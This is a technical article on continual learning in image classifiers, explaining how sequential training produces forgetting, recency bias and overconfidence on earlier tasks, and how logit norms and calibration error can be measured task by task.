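# Overconfidence and Recency Bias in Continual Learning: Logit Norms and Calibration Error on Earlier Tasks

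## Sequential training, replay and what a model's confidence means

In continual learning, one model learns from a series of datasets that arrive one after another, with little or no access to the earlier ones. Most experiments use image classifiers. A classifier trained this way loses much of its accuracy on earlier datasets, and its predictions lean towards whatever it learned last, which is called recency bias. The probabilities it assigns to its answers also become less reliable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *IDER* that continual learners are often poorly calibrated and overconfident, and that recency bias makes the problem worse.

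### Training on one task after another

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and some months later on photographs of cows and horses. Each stage, with its own data, is called a task (or, in some papers, an "experience" or "context"). The simplest way to handle the second task is naive fine-tuning, which continues training from the first task's weights using only the new photographs. The updates then reduce the error on cows and horses without taking into account the error on cats and dogs. Accuracy on the first task usually drops sharply, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

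Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that these changes do not cancel out, even after a small amount of new training. The same network can learn both tasks when training interleaves them, so limited capacity does not explain the forgetting.

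In *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024) split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. Naive fine-tuning ended at 19.86% accuracy over all ten digits, compared with 93.00% for joint training, where the model gets the data of all tasks together. A model that recognised only the last two digits, but did so perfectly, would score about 20%, so the fine-tuned model retained practically nothing from the first four tasks.

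Joint training is the obvious solution, and companies periodically retrain from scratch for this reason, at considerable cost. But it is not always possible. In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) give the examples of robots with little storage and health applications, where the law may forbid keeping patients' data for long.

### What the model has to work out at test time

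The problem's difficulty depends a good deal on what the tester asks the model. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three settings in *Three types of incremental learning*, and the animal classifier can illustrate all of them.

In task-incremental learning, each test image comes with the identity of its task. If the image belongs to the first task, the model only has to choose between cat and dog. A designer can give every task its own output layer or even its own network. With separate networks, there is no forgetting.

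In class-incremental learning, the model doesn't get that information. It must choose among cat, dog, cow and horse, so it has to tell a cat from a cow even though no stage of training contained both. Recency bias is easy to see here because it shows up in the predicted labels. Masana and colleagues tabulated which classes a naively fine-tuned model chose for each task's images, and found that it assigned a large share of the images from earlier tasks to classes from the latest one.

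In domain-incremental learning, the four animals stay the same but the kind of picture changes, for example from photographs to paintings. The model has to identify only the animal, not the kind of picture. No class is newer than the others, so any recency bias must appear in other ways, such as worse predictions or smaller outputs on photographs after the model has trained on paintings.

The setting depends on the test as well as the data. With the MNIST digits, for instance, van de Ven and colleagues could have a model predict which of the ten digits an image shows (class-incremental) or only whether the digit is odd or even (domain-incremental), in which case 0 and 2 count as the same class. An accuracy or calibration figure means little without knowing what the model had to predict.

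Four benchmarks recur in this literature.

| Benchmark | Setting | Usual division into tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | class-incremental | 5 tasks of 2 classes |
| Split CIFAR-100 | class-incremental | 10 tasks of 10 classes |
| Tiny-ImageNet | class-incremental | 10 tasks of 20 classes |
| DN4IL | domain-incremental | 6 tasks, the same 100 classes in each |

The first three are collections of small photographs, split by class. *Dual Cognitive Architecture* (Gowda et al., 2023) introduced DN4IL to provide a harder domain-incremental test than the rotated or scrambled digits that had been standard. DN4IL's domains are real photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick line drawings, and it has 67,080 training images and 19,464 test images.

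The divisions into tasks are conventions, and not all papers follow them. Gowda and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 into 5 or 20 tasks. With the same replay method and 500 stored images, final accuracy fell from 28.02% with 5 tasks to 21.49% with 10 and 16.52% with 20. Results on "Split CIFAR-100" from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### The replay buffer

Replay is perhaps the most widely used defence against forgetting. The developer keeps a small store of images from earlier tasks, called the replay buffer, and mixes them into later training. In the plain version, experience replay, the program starts each training step on cows and horses by drawing one batch of current images and another from the buffer, which holds some of the old cats and dogs. It computes the ordinary classification loss on each batch, adds the two losses (sometimes with weights), and updates the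 model once on the sum. At the end of the task, the program adds some cow and horse images to the buffer, removing some older images if it is full.

This approximates interleaved training, but the proportions are lopsided. A common buffer for Split CIFAR-100 holds 2,000 images. During the tenth task those must cover 90 old classes, which comes to about 22 images per class, while each new class arrives with up to 500. Forgetting slows down and does not stop. In an experiment on Split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, reported in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), accuracy on the first task dropped from 98.7% to 18.5% by the end of the fifth. (Some of that drop reflects a harder question. At first the model chooses between two classes, at the end among ten.)

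The stored images, or exemplars, also stop being useful as a test, because the model trains repeatedly on the same few until it gets nearly all of them right. Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025), in *T-CIL*, found almost 100% accuracy on the exemplars of Split CIFAR-100 after the last task, but far lower accuracy on unseen test images from the old tasks. Measuring how a model behaves on an earlier task therefore requires images from that task that were not used in training.

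### From logits to confidence

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

After its second task, the animal classifier might give a photograph of a cat logits of 4 for cow, 2 for cat, 0 for dog and −2 for horse. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 1.0 and 0.1, which sum to 63.1.

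| Class | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 4 | 86% | 64% |
| Cat | 2 | 12% | 24% |
| Dog | 0 | 2% | 9% |
| Horse | −2 | 0.2% | 3% |

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Here it wrongly predicts "cow" with 86% confidence.

The last column shows the effect of temperature, a positive number *T* by which one divides all logits before the softmax:

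p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_k is the logit of class k. Ordinary softmax has *T* = 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, and a lower one sharpens them; at *T* = 0.5 the same logits would give 98% for cow. The order of the classes never changes, so a developer who adjusts the temperature after training changes the confidence and leaves every answer as it was. The photograph above is still a cow at any temperature.

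### Large logits, high confidence and overconfidence

Overconfidence and recency bias are different quantities, though they often occur together in continual learning. An evaluation that confuses them can attribute a problem to the wrong task.

The size of the logits is usually measured by the logit norm, the Euclidean length of the logit vector, which is about 4.9 in the example. Adding 10 to every logit gives 14, 12, 10 and 8 and raises the norm to 22.4, but the confidence stays at 86% because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling the original logits instead raises the confidence to 98%. Large logits can therefore occur with high confidence, but they don't guarantee it.

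Judging whether a model's confidence is too high requires labels as well as the model's outputs. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still inaccurate, for example if it is right half the time and its confidence is always 50%. A model is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy on the same samples.

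A model can be more overconfident on a task where its confidence is lower. Suppose a model has 95% confidence and 92% accuracy on the latest task, and 70% confidence and 30% accuracy on an earlier one. Someone looking only at confidence would worry about the latest task, even though confidence exceeds accuracy by 3 percentage points there and by 40 on the earlier task.

Real models show the same pattern. Serra and Buettner (2025), in *DATS*, plotted average confidence per task at the end of training on two datasets, and in both the latest task stood clearly above the earlier ones. So confidence on old material does come down. The trouble is that accuracy comes down much further. Yun, Choi and Han (2026), in *MT-CC*, followed the first task through the whole sequence, in models trained with replay and averaged over five runs:

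| First task of | Accuracy / confidence after first task | After middle task | After final task | Final gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 98.79% / 96.06% | 72.69% / 92.09% | 20.37% / 91.38% | 71.01 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 85.62% / 92.60% | 42.38% / 79.14% | 30.84% / 75.08% | 44.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 70.60% / 88.47% | 9.10% / 68.69% | 4.70% / 69.82% | 65.12 |

On Split CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 78 points, while confidence fell by fewer than 5. On Tiny-ImageNet, confidence rose slightly in the second half of the sequence while accuracy roughly halved. The Tiny-ImageNet model was already overconfident by 18 points before it trained on a second task, whereas the CIFAR-10 model began slightly underconfident. Not all overconfidence on an old task therefore comes from sequential training, and working out how much does requires the overconfidence measured just after the model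 learned that task.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, naive fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100 ended with 7.90% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 72.44% (the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence). Confidence cannot be 72 points below an accuracy of 8%, so nearly all of that gap must be overconfidence. This contradicts the well-known drawing that opens their paper, in which a model's accuracy on cats declines over time and its confidence declines much faster, which would leave it underconfident.

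### When a low-confidence warning fails

Confidence is useful for deciding when not to trust a model. Li and colleagues describe a user who discards any prediction below a set confidence level, or a system that calls for a human. Serra and Buettner give the example of a hospital that keeps training a classifier for skin lesions, which should pass difficult cases to a person. The classifier learns the most common kinds first, such as melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles), and rarer ones as data come in. The common lesions are therefore the most exposed to forgetting. If the classifier's confidence stays high while its accuracy on them falls, doctors won't see the rise in referrals that falling confidence would have caused.

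The Split CIFAR-10 figures from Yun and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many errors would escape review if a system referred every image below 80% confidence to a human. Just after the first task, with accuracy near 99%, this rule would have looked very safe. By the end of training, average confidence on first-task images was still 91.38%, but only about 20% of the answers were right. At most 43% of the images could have been below the threshold, because a larger share would have pulled the average below 91.38% even if confidence on all the others were 100%. At least 57% would therefore have gone unreviewed. Even if these included every correct answer, more than a third of all first-task images would have been misclassified and not referred to a human.

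## Why training on the latest task enlarges its logits

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Much of the recency bias in class-incremental learning follows from the gradient of this loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as each logit changes:

gradient for class k = p_k − y_k

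Here p_k is the model's probability for class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Training moves the logits against the gradient, so each update raises the logit of the correct class and lowers all the others. The incorrect classes with the highest probabilities drop the most. *Revisiting Softmax Masking* (Kim, Kwon and Kim, 2023) calls these two effects pull and push. It points out that a new task's images push down the logits of earlier classes, with no images of those classes to pull them back up.

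### Five updates on one photograph

Suppose the animal classifier has learned cats and dogs and now receives its first photograph of a cow (leaving horses out for simplicity). Its logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for cow, which gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A step of size one on the logits takes 0.67 from cat and 0.24 from dog and adds 0.91 to cow. Repeating the step on the same photograph gives these values:

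| Step | Cat | Dog | Cow | Probability of cow | Logit norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9% | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 30% | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 55% | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 2.06 | 71% | 2.18 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.35 | 79% | 2.40 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 84% | 2.59 |

The logits always sum to 3, so the cow logit rises by exactly as much as the cat and dog logits fall combined. The logit norm falls at first, because the large logits for the wrong answers shrink before the right one has grown, and it passes its starting value only at the fourth step. Logit norms recorded at the very start of a new task could therefore show a dip. The push on an old class also weakens as its probability falls, so the cat logit drops by 0.67 in the first step and only 0.12 in the fifth.

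### From the logits to the output layer

Real training changes the model's weights, and these affect all images at once. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers *h*, called its features, and the output layer computes each logit as w_k · h + b_k, with a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for every class. With learning rate η, one update is:

w_k ← w_k − η (p_k − y_k) h

b_k ← b_k − η (p_k − y_k)

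During the second task without replay, y_k is 0 for cat and dog on every image. Their biases fall at each step, and their weight vectors move away from the features of the current images. This continues until the training data includes cats or dogs again. In many image networks, including the ResNets common in this literature, the features are never negative, so without weight decay each entry of the cat weight vector can only fall or stay the same.

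The model computes a cat photograph's logits with the same weights, so the updates on cows change them too. If the cat photograph's features are *h′*, each of its logits changes by (h · h′ + 1) / (h · h + 1) times the change in the same logit for the cow photograph. Suppose this ratio is one half, and the cat photograph starts with the same logits as above, 2, 1 and 0, so the model labels it a cat with 67% confidence. After the five updates, its logits are 1.17, 0.55 and 1.28, and the model labels it a cow with 42% confidence, although its features have not changed.

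This algebra holds for any classifier with such an output layer, as long as the features stay fixed. *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2022) gives the same explanation in words. It attributes the bias against old classes to the softmax loss, which reduces the magnitude of their logits when there is no old data. Strictly, the loss reduces their value, so a logit that is already negative moves further from zero and increases the logit norm.

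### Freezing the weights of absent classes

If the push on absent classes causes recency bias, blocking it should remove the bias. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2025) tests this on CIFAR-100 without a replay buffer. The models first trained on 50 classes and then on 99 short tasks of at most 2,000 images each. Every class had a 15% chance of appearing in each short task, so old classes sometimes came back. The paper compares naive fine-tuning with EWC and MAS, two methods that penalise changes to the weights most important for earlier tasks.

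When the gradient reached the output weights of all classes, the accuracy of all three methods collapsed. How well a model recognised a class depended on how recently it had been trained on that class, and protecting the rest of the network with EWC or MAS did not prevent this. Restricting the loss to the classes in the current task froze the output weights of the others. This removed much of the recency bias, and the models could still tell classes from earlier tasks apart.

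Much forgetting also remained, averaging between 12 and 26 percentage points. Average accuracy over the sequence was 36.2% for fine-tuning, 47.7% for EWC and 49.3% for MAS, against 69.8% for joint training. The test is good evidence that the push causes a large part of the bias in predicted labels, but it measured only accuracy, so the push's contribution to the differences in logit norms and confidence is still a guess.

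Kim and colleagues found a similar result in ordinary class-incremental learning, where classes do not return except through replay. They masked the logits of all classes outside the current task. On Split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, this cut average forgetting from 59.0 to 26.3 points and raised final accuracy from 49.4% to 61.8%. With 5,120 stored images, accuracy fell slightly, from 84.3% to 82.6%. Presumably the stored images already offset most of the push, while the mask still removed comparisons between old and new classes that the model needed to learn.

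Some bias should remain after either intervention. With the loss restricted, the logit for cow can rise only if the logit for horse falls, and vice versa, so training no longer steadily raises the logits of new classes while lowering those of old ones. But the correct class's logit can still grow without limit, and the features keep changing. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) links the bias to the whole model and reports that simply zeroing the final layer does not help. *Adaptive Retention & Correction* (2024) likewise attributes forgetting mainly to features that overfit the new task and an output layer biased towards new classes.

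### Why logits grow after the answer is right

In the table above, the cow logit was still rising at the fifth step, although the model had been giving the right answer since the second. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, explain this by separating the length of the logit vector from its direction. Multiplying all logits by the same factor *s* changes only the length. The effect on the loss is:

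slope of the loss in s = (average of the logits, weighted by probability) − (logit of the correct class)

If the correct class has the largest logit, the average is below it and the slope is negative at every scale, so scaling up the logits always reduces the loss. In the fourth row of updates, for instance, doubling all the logits would raise the probability of cow from 79% to 97% and cut the loss from 0.23 to 0.03. The loss never reaches zero, so larger logits would always reduce it further. The slope is positive for the starting logits, which is why the norm fell at first.

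The mathematics shows only that larger logits lower the training loss. How far the logits grow in practice depends on the length of training and on weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. Wei and colleagues plotted the logit norm during training and found that it kept rising. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) restates their argument more cautiously, saying that a model may tend to increase the norm on training samples it already classifies correctly.

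In continual learning, those samples come mostly from the latest task. The model has just had thousands of updates on cows and horses, nearly all of which pushed it toward larger logit norms, and without replay it has had none on cats and dogs since. The norms should therefore be largest on the latest task, which can be checked by measuring them separately for each task.

However, Wei and colleagues found that the norm also rose on out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data. Logits therefore grow even for images that did not cause the growth, and these may well include images from earlier tasks. A model that has forgotten how to recognise cats could then give a cat image large logits in favour of the wrong animal. This might explain why confidence on the first task stayed so high in the Split CIFAR-10 experiment of Yun and colleagues, but it is only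 an inference, since Wei and colleagues did not train their models on a sequence of tasks.

### The imbalance that replay leaves

Replay again provides examples that raise the old classes' logits, but fewer per class than the new classes get. Suppose that in the last task of Split CIFAR-10, each batch holds 32 current images from 2 classes and 32 buffer images from the 8 earlier classes. Each new class then has 16 images per batch on average, and each old class has 4.

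Summed over many batches, the gradient on a class's bias equals the total probability that the model gave to the class minus the number of its images. The bias settles only when these are equal, so that the average probability the model gives each class matches the class's share of the training images. Here that share is 25% for a new class and 6.25% for an old one. The model therefore learns the class proportions in its batches as well as what the animals or vehicles look like.

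Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax*, describe the same effect with Bayes' rule. The probability of a class given an image is proportional to the probability of the image given the class, times the frequency of the class (its prior). In logarithms, the ideal logit is a sum of two terms:

logit of class k = ln P(image | class k) + ln P(class k)

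A new class that appears four times as often as an old one starts with an advantage of ln 4, or about 1.39. If an image fits both equally well, the new class gets four times the probability of the old one.

If half of each batch comes from the current task and half from a buffer that holds only old images, and all tasks are the same size, the ratio in task *t* is *t* − 1. The offset is then zero in the second task, 0.69 in the third, 1.39 in the fifth and 2.20 in the tenth. A larger buffer makes the old images more varied but does not change the offset, because each old class still appears just as rarely in the batches.

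In practice the ratio can be higher, because some programs add current images to the buffer during the task. Huang and colleagues use reservoir sampling, which gives every image seen so far the same chance of a place in the buffer, so by the end of the fifth task, a fifth of the buffer comes from that task. Each new class then makes up 30% of the training images and each old class 5%, so the ratio is 6 and the offset is 1.79.

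In *Online Bias Correction for Task-Free Continual Learning*, Chrysakis and Moens (2023) explain, with theory and experiments, how experience replay biases a model's outputs towards recent data. Replay adds the loss on the current stream to the loss on the buffer, so the total would favour recent data even if the buffer perfectly represented all the data so far. They conclude that the output layer needs to be trained separately from the layers below it.

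Huang and colleagues prove that, if the images of each class look the same throughout the sequence, choosing the class under which the image is most probable, regardless of how often each class appears, gives the lowest error averaged over classes. The offset of 1.39 is exact for an ideal model that outputs the true probabilities of its training mixture, which a real network may not do. The offset hardly matters for an image that clearly belongs to one class, so it should do most harm where forgetting has already made the old classes hard to recognise.

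Results on Split CIFAR-100 with a single pass over the data fit this explanation. Naive fine-tuning assigned all test images to classes of the latest task, and experience replay assigned about 38% of them to those classes, when the correct share was 10%. When Huang and colleagues corrected for class frequency during training, predictions were spread nearly evenly across tasks, which is fairly strong evidence that this part of the bias comes from class frequency. But with 2,000 stored images, the correction raised accuracy only from 19.8% to 27.0%, so most of the errors had other causes.

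They also compared two ways of estimating the frequencies. Counting the classes in the latest batch gave the 27.0%, while calculating them from the current data stream and the buffer as a whole gave 22.1%. They conjecture that the bias follows the class proportions in the last few updates more closely than those over a longer period.

If old classes are rare enough, the imbalance also damages the features. *Asymptotic Analysis of Shallow and Deep Forgetting in Replay with Neural Collapse* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) describes how the features of under-represented classes shrink towards zero and their output weights converge to constant vectors when these classes fall below a critical share of the training data. This leaves the model little basis for telling them apart. In the paper's experiments, training on batches with equal numbers of examples from every class, old and new,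 counteracted this.

### When every task has the same classes

Domain-incremental learning, as when paintings of the four animals follow photographs of them, needs a different explanation. Every class appears in both tasks, so each one gets both pull and push throughout, and if the animals are equally common in both tasks, there is no frequency offset either. At any given moment, the model applies the same output weights and biases to photographs and paintings, so if its logits are larger for paintings, the difference must come from the features.

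Any part of the feature vector orthogonal to all the output weight vectors adds nothing to the logits, however large it is. An image from an earlier task can therefore have a large feature norm but small logits.

Lanzillotta and colleagues offer a possible explanation that starts from neural collapse, a pattern that many networks approach when training continues long after the training error reaches zero. The features of all training images in a class gather around the class mean. The class means spread out as evenly as possible, and the output weights line up with them. All the differences between classes then lie in a small subspace, with one dimension fewer than there are classes.

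Lanzillotta and colleagues' central hypothesis is that, without replay, forgotten images behave like images the model never learned, with features that on average have no component in the subspace the model is using. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, soon after each change of task, the feature means of old classes dropped out of this subspace almost entirely and looked just like those of classes the model had yet to encounter. Such an average feature vector gives every class nearly the same evidence, so the prediction is close to uniform. They prove that, under neural collapse, this geometry is equivalent to the greater uncertainty that models show on unfamiliar inputs.

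If photographs drop out of the subspace in this way and paintings stay in it, paintings will on average have the larger logits.

In the theory, once the output weights line up with the class means, gradient updates change features only inside the subspace. Whatever remains of the old classes outside it changes only through weight decay, which multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, both common choices, the remainder halves about every 14,000 steps. The proof applies to models that have converged, given a small enough learning rate and images that fit the hypothesis. Forgotten images have been observed to fit it, but this has not been proved. The paper also acknowledges that the theory leaves out the early part of training on a task, which probably matters a lot for how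 forgetting begins.

The theorem about the vanishing mean applies to the average over images, not to each image. It also predicts that the spread of forgotten images grows with the size of the current classes' means. One photograph of a cow may therefore get a large logit for horse and another a large logit for cat, while the average over all the photographs stays near zero. This would reconcile the theory with the high confidence on forgotten tasks that Yun and colleagues measured, but nobody has shown that it causes that confidence.

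The experiments also differ from the example of photographs and paintings because Lanzillotta and colleagues built their domain-incremental tasks by dividing a dataset's classes among the tasks and reusing the same labels. The first label might stand for apples in one task and buses in the next. A painted cow has much more in common with a photographed cow than a bus has with an apple, so old images may well keep more of their place in the subspace on a benchmark such as DN4IL.

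### Forgetting in the features and in the classifier

A model can lose accuracy on an old task because its features no longer separate the task's classes, or because the features still separate them but the output layer no longer classifies them correctly. Lanzillotta and colleagues call the first deep forgetting and the second shallow forgetting. To measure deep forgetting, they freeze the network, train a new linear classifier on its features for the old task, and measure how much that classifier's accuracy has dropped since the model learned the task. Shallow forgetting is the drop in the accuracy of the model's own outputs over the same period.

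They measured deep and shallow forgetting on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a dataset of 200 bird species, with several network types. Small replay buffers prevented most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting declined much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the model replayed nearly all the old data. Domain-incremental models showed about as much deep forgetting as class-incremental ones. Pretrained models showed hardly any deep forgetting, so most of their lost accuracy came from the output layer.

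The paper attributes the gap to the small number of stored images. During training, the features of the few stored cats become almost identical, while those of unseen cats remain spread out. Many boundaries between cats and cows then classify the stored images perfectly, and the loss does not favour the one that would also work for the unseen cats. Stored images also end up further from the centre than unseen images of the same class, which probably gives them larger logits. If so, a logit norm measured on the buffer would be too high for the old task as a whole.

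To check these two effects, the authors built a linear classifier from the true means and spreads of the features, then replaced these with estimates from the buffer. Using the buffer's means lowered accuracy, and using its estimates of both means and spreads lowered it below the network's own accuracy.

Their proof that even a small buffer keeps old classes separable has a weaker basis than this experiment, because it assumes that old features shift smoothly from the out-of-distribution pattern to the fully collapsed one as the buffer grows. They say this simplifies what happens in practice. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) still describes the generalisation of replay as insufficiently understood. It separates the error caused by a finite memory from the error caused by reusing that memory. Both arise even when a model works directly on raw inputs and learns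 no features, so neural collapse can worsen the mismatch between stored and unseen images but cannot be its only cause.

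## How to measure logit norms task by task

Predicted labels cannot reveal recency bias in domain-incremental learning, so *Gradual Divergence for Seamless Adaptation* (Jeeveswaran, Arani and Zonooz, 2024) instead compares the size of the logits on the first and last domains. The measurement needs only a trained model and some test images, but interpreting it is harder because several things besides recency bias can change a logit norm.

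### Running the measurement

After the last task, the evaluator runs held-out images from every task through the model and saves the full logit vector and the true label for each. The logit norm for one image with *K* classes is:

‖z‖ = √(z_1² + z_2² + … + z_K²)

This gives a distribution of norms for each task. Medians and quartiles are more informative than averages, since a few images with very large logits can change an average a lot.

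The model should be in evaluation mode when logit norms are measured. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using a mean and a variance. In training mode, the layers compute these statistics from the current batch, so a batch of photographs from an earlier task would get statistics that suit photographs. In evaluation mode, the layers use running averages from training, which come mostly from the latest task. The model will also use these averages when deployed. Bhat, Niesten and colleagues (2025) note in *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* that continual learning worsens the mismatch between the two modes.

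Suppose the animal classifier learned photographs first and paintings last, with these median norms (invented for illustration):

| | Photographs | Paintings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task when it was new | 11 | 12 | 1.09 |
| Both tasks after the last one | 8 | 12 | 1.50 |
| Jointly trained model | 10 | 11 | 1.10 |

In the middle row, the logits for paintings are 50% larger than those for photographs, but recency probably explains only part of that difference. The jointly trained model, which had no latest task, also gives paintings logits that are 10% larger, so paintings probably produce larger logits anyway. Dividing 1.5 by 1.1 leaves a factor of about 1.36 for the order of training. The first row shows that this factor came from the norms for photographs, which shrank from 11 to 8 after training switched to paintings. If they had been 8 from the start, the explanation would have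 to be something else, such as longer training on the later task.

The joint model's ratio is more useful than its absolute norms. Logits keep growing during training, so a joint model that trained for longer may have larger logits on every task. If joint training is impossible, training a second model on the tasks in reverse order is a reasonable substitute. Either way, the evaluator should repeat the whole sequence with several random seeds, because testing one model on thousands of images gives a very precise median for that model but doesn't measure how much the median varies between training runs.

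It also helps to average the norms separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose the average norm in both tasks is 10 for images the model gets right and 6 for those it gets wrong. With 90% accuracy on the latest task and 30% on an earlier one, the overall averages are 9.6 and 7.2. These averages differ only because the model makes more mistakes on the earlier task. For calibration, the norms of the wrong answers matter most, since large logits for a wrong class usually mean a confident mistake.

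### Why buffer images cannot stand in for a test set

The replay buffer may be the only source of old images if the developer has deleted everything else, but the model has trained on these images far more often than on any others. Jeeveswaran and colleagues trained for 50 epochs per task, with batches of 32 current and 32 stored images. An average DN4IL task has about 11,180 training images, so it takes about 17,500 steps. With a buffer of 200 images, the model trains on each stored image about 2,800 times during a single task, compared with 50 times for each current image.

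As the previous section explained, the norms of stored images are probably too large to represent the old task. Dark Experience Replay and its variants add a more direct problem, because they train the model to reproduce the logits saved with each stored image. This keeps the norms on those images close to their old values, so they could look stable even while the norms on unseen images collapse.

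Two hundred images are also very few for DN4IL, which has 600 combinations of class and domain. Even if the images were spread evenly, two thirds of the combinations would have none.

The latest task should also be measured on held-out images, because comparing its training images with held-out images from earlier tasks would exaggerate the difference in logit norms. If the original test sets no longer exist, the developer needs to set aside some images from each task before training on it and keep them out of the buffer.

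### What the norm depends on

These three-class examples show that logit norm and confidence are only loosely connected. The third column gives the norm after subtracting the mean logit from each logit, and the fourth gives the difference between the two largest logits.

| Logits | Norm | Norm after subtracting the mean | Top-two gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 4.12 | 2.94 | 3 | 0.94 |
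| 8, 2, 0 | 8.25 | 5.89 | 6 | 0.997 |
| 14, 11, 10 | 20.42 | 2.94 | 3 | 0.94 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 8.66 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3.6, 3.6, 0 | 5.09 | 2.94 | 0 | 0.49 |

The first three rows show the effects of scaling and shifting described earlier. In the fourth row, the model assigns equal probability to every class, yet the logit norm is larger than in the second row, where the model assigns almost all the probability to one class.

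Subtracting the mean solves this problem. The squared norm is the sum of two parts, where z̄ is the average logit:

‖z‖² = K z̄² + Σ_k (z_k − z̄)²

Softmax ignores the first part, so an evaluator should report the square root of the second, the centred norm.

With ordinary cross-entropy training, the correction may be small. The gradients on the logits sum to zero (which is why the logits in the five-step example always summed to 3), so plain gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the output weight vectors, apart from weight decay. When this sum is fixed, the average logit depends only on the starting weights and the current features. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam do not preserve that sum, nor do losses that act on the logits directly, like those in Dark Experience Replay. The correction is therefore most important when comparing training methods.

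The number of classes also has to stay fixed. If one logit is 4 and all the others are 0, the norm is 4 however many classes there are, but the confidence is 86% with 10 classes and 36% with 100. If the logits instead keep the same standard deviation, going from 10 classes to 100 multiplies the centred norm by √10, or about 3.2.

In class-incremental learning, the model gains outputs with every task, which makes it awkward to compare a task's current logit norms with its earlier ones. On Split CIFAR-100, the evaluator can compute the first task's norms both times from the logits of its original 10 classes, to see whether the scores for those classes have become less distinct. To compare tasks with each other at the end of training, the evaluator needs all 100 logits for every image. Domain-incremental learning avoids the problem because the number of outputs stays the same.

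The last row of the table is the reason to report the top-two gap as well. Its centred norm is the same as in the first row, but there the model clearly prefers one class and here it is torn between two. For a gap of δ, the confidence must lie in this range:

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−δ)) ≤ confidence < 1 / (1 + e^(−δ))

The confidence is at its lower limit when all the other classes tie for second place, and at its upper limit when all but the top two have negligible probability. With two classes, the limits are equal. A gap of 3 means a confidence between 91% and 95% with three classes, but between 17% and 95% with 100. So the gap doesn't replace the confidence either, but it stays the same when a constant is added to every logit, and it shows when the top two classes are nearly tied, which the norm doesn't.

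Finally, each logit mixes several properties of the network. Lin, Feng and Lee (2026), in *DLER*, write the logit of class k as:

z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos(w_k, h) + b_k

Biases aside, a class's logit is the product of the length of its weight vector, the length ‖h‖ of the image's feature vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. The feature length is the same for every class, so doubling it doubles every logit, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. If paintings have larger logits than photographs, recording ‖h‖ as well shows whether the paintings' features are longer or merely better aligned with the output weights.

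### Does a larger norm mean overconfidence?

Larger logit norms do not always mean overconfidence, contrary to the claim by Jeeveswaran and colleagues, citing Chrysakis and Moens, that they "directly translate into overconfident predictions". The claim depends on two separate steps, the first of which is that a larger norm means higher confidence. The table above contains counterexamples to this step. It holds if all the logits grow by the same factor, which is roughly what happens late in training on images the model already classifies correctly.

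The second step, inferring overconfidence from confidence, requires knowing the model's accuracy. In the class-incremental experiments described earlier, the model was most confident on the latest task but more overconfident on earlier ones. If the norms followed confidence, the task with the largest norm would not be the one with the most overconfidence.

A weaker version of the claim has some support. Yun and colleagues tested the top-two gap rather than the norm, on CIFAR-100. They sorted test images into ten equal groups by the size of the gap and found the temperature that best corrected each group's probabilities. They did this for a jointly trained model and for one trained on ten tasks in sequence with replay. These are the averages over five runs:

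| Group, from smallest gap to largest | Joint training | Sequential training |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| 3rd | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| 5th | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 7th | 1.96 | 2.36 |
| 9th | 2.04 | 2.99 |
| 10th | 2.10 | 3.82 |

The joint model's logits were about twice as large as they should have been, whether the gap was small or large. In the sequentially trained model, the required correction more than doubled from the smallest gaps to the largest. For example, an image with a gap of 8 and only two plausible classes has a confidence of 99.97%. The joint model's temperature for the top group would reduce this to about 98%, and the sequential model's would reduce it to 89%.

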